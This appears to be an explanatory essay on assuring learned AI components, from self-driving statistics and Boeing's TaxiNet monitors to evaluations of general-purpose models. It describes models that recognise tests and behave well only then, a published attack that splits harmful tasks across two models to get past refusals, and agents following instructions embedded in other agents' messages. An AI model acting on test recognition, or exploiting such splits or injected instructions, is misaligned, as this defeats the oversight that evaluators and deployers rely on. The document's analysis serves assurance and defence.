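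Several of the methods that engineers use for hand-written software work poorly on trained networks. For a network that estimates altitude from images, engineers can label each training image with the right altitude, but nobody can write a complete rule for which arrangements of pixels mean 500 metres, so verification has no full specification to work from. Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because a network consists largely of multiplications and additions, and a single image can run nearly every statement. Engineers also cannot write contracts between layers, because the numbers that one layer passes to the next have no agreed meaning.

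Retraining is the other difficulty. If the capsule's network performs badly in haze, engineers can train it on hazy images, but this may also change its answers in clear air. The earlier tests were run on the old network, so their results may not hold for the retrained one. Good partitioning can still protect the rest of the capsule's software from the change, but the network usually has no smaller part that engineers can retest on its own.

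### The dependability view

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) applies the critical-systems tradition to systems ranging from self-driving cars to large language models. Their *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) divides that tradition into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify it, and write an assurance case for the whole system.

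Learned components make the specification and verification steps hard, because nobody knows in detail how they work. A general-purpose model also makes the first five steps hard, since its developer doesn't know what systems customers will put it in. This is a serious problem because those five are the steps where aircraft software has gone wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argue for the second, relying on the learned component as little as possible. They recommend treating it as an untrusted black box and checking its outputs with a guard, ideally a simple program that engineers can assure by conventional means.

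How well a guard can catch a learned component's errors depends on how hard the component's answers are to check. AI-written proofs are the best case, since a conventional program can reject a wrong one. Pedestrian recognition is much harder to check, because any guard that checks whether the road is clear has to perceive the road, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may need machine learning to do so. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they say that the dependability tradition offers no way to assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by learned perception. A second network can help if it makes different mistakes from the first, but someone then has to show that its mistakes are different.

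### What 270 million driverless miles support

Self-driving cars depend on learned perception, and their public record is long enough to compare with the statistics of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road accidents in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, which is another instance of the 3/T bound. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

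Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not collect this evidence before releasing the cars, and that supporting other claims might take hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since come close to the 275 million miles by carrying passengers. In September 2026, it published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The analysis compares the cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. The table also includes totals calculated from these figures and the number of serious crashes avoided, which comes from Waymo's safety data page.

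| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Implied total for human drivers | Implied total for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. If Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number over the same distance is about 7.8. That would still be 87% below the human total, provided the human estimate is right.

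The evidence on deaths, which the analysis groups with serious injuries, is much weaker. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would support an upper limit of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark. Whether there have been any deaths depends on which crashes are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another. If that death counts as a failure, the distance needed for RAND's claim rises to about 435 million miles. RAND's benchmark is also a national average that includes rural roads and motorways, so it is not the right comparison for city streets.

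Crash comparisons also depend on whether minor crashes count, because companies report scrapes involving automated cars that a human driver might never mention to the police. An outside analysis, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, estimated that 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a typical police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or one in roughly 780,000 miles, and the analysts concluded that they crashed less often than people. Waymo (2025) also publishes data files that let other researchers reproduce its results.

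These miles come from successive software versions and more than one type of vehicle. If ten versions had each driven 27 million miles without a death, each record alone could rule out only death rates above about 11 per 100 million miles. The earlier versions' miles are still relevant, but counting them in full assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. Waymo is also moving to a new vehicle and to cities such as Denver, which has far more snow than any of the five in the analysis.

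The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars have so far been involved in far fewer injuries than human drivers would have been in those places. It gives less support to claims about deaths or about how next year's software would perform in a snowstorm. Waymo had to justify its first driverless trips with other evidence, and it says that its cars go through a formal safety review before deployment. The growth of its service since those first trips resembles the "bootstrapping" that Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini describe for new airliners.

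### A neural network on the taxiway

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

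In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran the network on 11,108 images, counted its mistakes, and replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. This let a model checker calculate the chance that the whole system leaves the safe region within a given number of steps, without proving anything about the network's 24 layers. For 30 steps, the calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

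The system also includes a guard, which uses patterns in the network's internal values to predict when the network's estimate will be badly wrong. About 82% of the images passed this check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops. The table shows how often the network placed the aircraft in the correct one of five bands across the taxiway.

| True position | Images | Correct without the guard | Correct with the guard |
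|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 30% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 44% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 91% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 63% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 42% |

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but pointing right. If the network reports that it is pointing left, the controller turns it further right. In this coarse model, that turn takes it past 35 degrees. Using the error tables to add up the probabilities of the error combinations that lead to this command gives a 9.5% chance of failure at that step without the guard and 4.7% with it. The guard roughly halves the risk, but a system with these error rates is still far less reliable than an airliner. The method is more valuable than these results because it connects a network's measured accuracy to the safety of the aircraft.

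Păsăreanu and colleagues state openly that they assume the images are a representative, independent sample and that conditions in service do not drift away from them. Two other assumptions are easier to overlook. In calculating confidence limits, they treated any error that never occurred in the sample as impossible. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the 3/T rule the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. The model also gives every picture the same 18% chance of failing the guard's check, which puts the chance of three failures in a row at about 0.6%. The real chance is probably higher, because glare that spoils one picture is likely to spoil the next.

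The accuracy table also shows why a network's overall accuracy is not a composable property. The network does best near the centre line, where most of its training took place. If engineers replaced the controller with one that let the aircraft wander more, the camera would capture more images from the edges and the same network would make more mistakes.

In a second paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network out altogether. They used a version of the technique that Giannakopoulou and colleagues had applied to NASA software to calculate the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the aircraft would stay safe. When the network had 303 possible outputs, the controller and aircraft together had 92,709 states, while the assumption had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

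The assumption allows the network to give some incorrect outputs. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right and pointing right, three of the nine outputs in a simpler version are acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left. Boeing has used results like this to help write requirements for the network.

Nobody could prove that the network satisfies the assumption, so the researchers turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the system whenever the network's outputs violate it. The monitored model met both safety rules, however wrong the network was. But the chance that the monitor will intervene approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though it does so more slowly when the network is more accurate. The guarantee is therefore useful only where an aircraft can safely stop, which is usually possible on a taxiway but not during a landing.

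### Contracts with probabilities

Other researchers give learned components contracts that hold with a stated probability. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines this probability as the share of possible runs in which the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the contracts of ten components each hold in 99.9% of runs, all ten hold at once in at least 99% of runs, whether or not their failures are independent.

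Under this definition, a run that breaks the assumption counts as a success. Suppose a camera network's contract assumes daylight, but 90% of the runs take place at night. If the network fails in half of the daylight runs, the contract still holds in 95% of all runs. Engineers therefore also need to know how often the assumption holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related point that a probabilistic guarantee has to keep its assumptions about inputs and statistics when engineers combine it with other guarantees.

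Aviation regulators have moved cautiously. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, covering systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work more closely with them. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, which amounts to stating the assumption in the component's contract. These documents are preparation for certification standards, not standards themselves.

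### Evaluations of general-purpose models

A taxiway system performs one task, so engineers can at least describe the images it will receive. A general-purpose model may write a letter for one customer and operate a company's software for another. Developers test such models with evaluations, which are sets of scored questions or tasks. Nobody has agreed on an operational profile for these models, so a score is not an estimate of how often the model will fail in use.

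Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake on one ordinary question in 10,000, but on one long task in 100. A customer who gives it long tasks 1% of the time will see a harmful mistake in about one request in 5,000, while one who does so half the time will see a mistake in about one in 200. An evaluation made up of 10% long tasks would give a rate of about one in 900, which is wrong for both customers. The developer could publish a separate rate for each kind of task, but customers keep finding new kinds.

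Malicious users make any such estimate less useful. A random sample might show that only one prompt in a billion produces instructions for a weapon, but somebody who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a model can be dangerous without failing, because it does a harmful task well.

The oracle is also weak because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, correctness in much office work is hard to specify and people can only say they know it when they see it. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect training to leave huge numbers of individually rare defects. If so, debugging such a model would resemble debugging the large IBM systems that Littlewood described.

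Evaluations can still expose a dangerous ability or a common failure, and a developer who runs the same evaluation on two models may learn which does better on those tasks. For a narrow application, a customer can also draw test cases at random from its own records and calculate a failure rate that is statistically valid, at least until the customer's use or the model changes.

### Models that recognise a test

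NASA's "test as you fly" rule addresses differences between test and flight conditions. An AI model poses a further problem because, unlike a thruster, it may detect signs of an evaluation, such as an artificial scenario or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave, and respond differently.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it passes 3,000 tests. If it recognised none of them, the results support a 95% upper confidence limit of one in 1,000 on its failure rate in real use. If it recognised 90%, only 300 of the tests are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognised all of them, the results set no limit. The tester can't tell which of these cases applies without knowing how many tests the model recognised, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

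Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose a newer model misbehaves less often than an older one in the same scenario, but its outputs also mention being tested more often. The newer model may be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both. Repeating the scenario would measure the difference more precisely but would not explain it. A tester would learn more by making the scenario harder to distinguish from real work, or by monitoring what the models do in ordinary use.

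### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace much of this testing with calculation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. The result would be a proof or a stated probability of safety. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a related programme, Safeguarded AI.

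Pairing an AI with a world model, a specification and a verifier is close to the compositional strategy. For a capsule, the world model would describe the atmosphere and the parachute, the specification would limit the landing speed, and the verifier would check the AI's commands before they took effect. The AI could remain opaque. Verification should also take less effort as AI systems get better at writing proofs.

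Bloomfield and Rushby say that most AI safety frameworks rely on weak assurance, and they treat the proposal as an exception. But they object that it covers only three of their eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, checking the safety requirements against the hazards, and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process. If nobody had thought of a parachute fire, for example, a proof about landing speed would not address it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that the missing steps may be implicit.

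Engineers can build a world model of a falling capsule's physics that is accurate enough for calculations, and then test it. Nobody has a comparable model of how people will react to an AI system's advice, or of everything its code might do on the internet. If the model comes from learned perception, its accuracy is also in doubt. The same objection applies equally to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, because a guard needs an accurate world model to recognise a dangerous action. Both approaches are most convincing for narrow tasks with well-understood physics or exact rules, and least convincing for open-ended tasks.

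### Agents in combination

Companies increasingly run AI models as agents, which take actions such as sending messages or changing files, and connect these agents to each other. Each agent may have passed its own evaluation, but this is evidence that the group will behave well only if the agents' good behaviour is composable.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that a safe result for each of two models is not enough to establish that the pair is safe. They divided harmful tasks into parts. A capable model that refuses harmful requests solved the difficult parts, which looked harmless on their own, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse did the rest. The combinations produced hacking scripts and insecure code much more often than either model could alone. The experiments tested deliberate misuse, so they don't show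 how often agents would cause such harm by accident.

Ordinary mistakes can also combine. Suppose one agent makes a dangerous error in one task out of 1,000, and a second agent checks its work and misses one error in 100. If the checker is equally likely to miss any kind of error, a dangerous one gets through in one task out of 100,000. But if both agents use the same model, the checker may share the blind spot that caused the error. If it misses half of the dangerous errors, one gets through in every 2,000 tasks. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for AI checkers that are both different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable.

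Contracts between agents are hard to write because agents usually communicate in ordinary language. A message that reports a test result can also contain an instruction, and the receiving agent may follow it. Partitioning is more promising because it does not depend on what the messages mean. A conventional program can deny an agent access to a payment system or to another agent's files, as the seL4 kernel kept the helicopter's compromised camera software away from its flight controls. This does not make the agents' advice correct, but if the mechanism is sound, it limits the damage they can do, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time somebody retrains a model.
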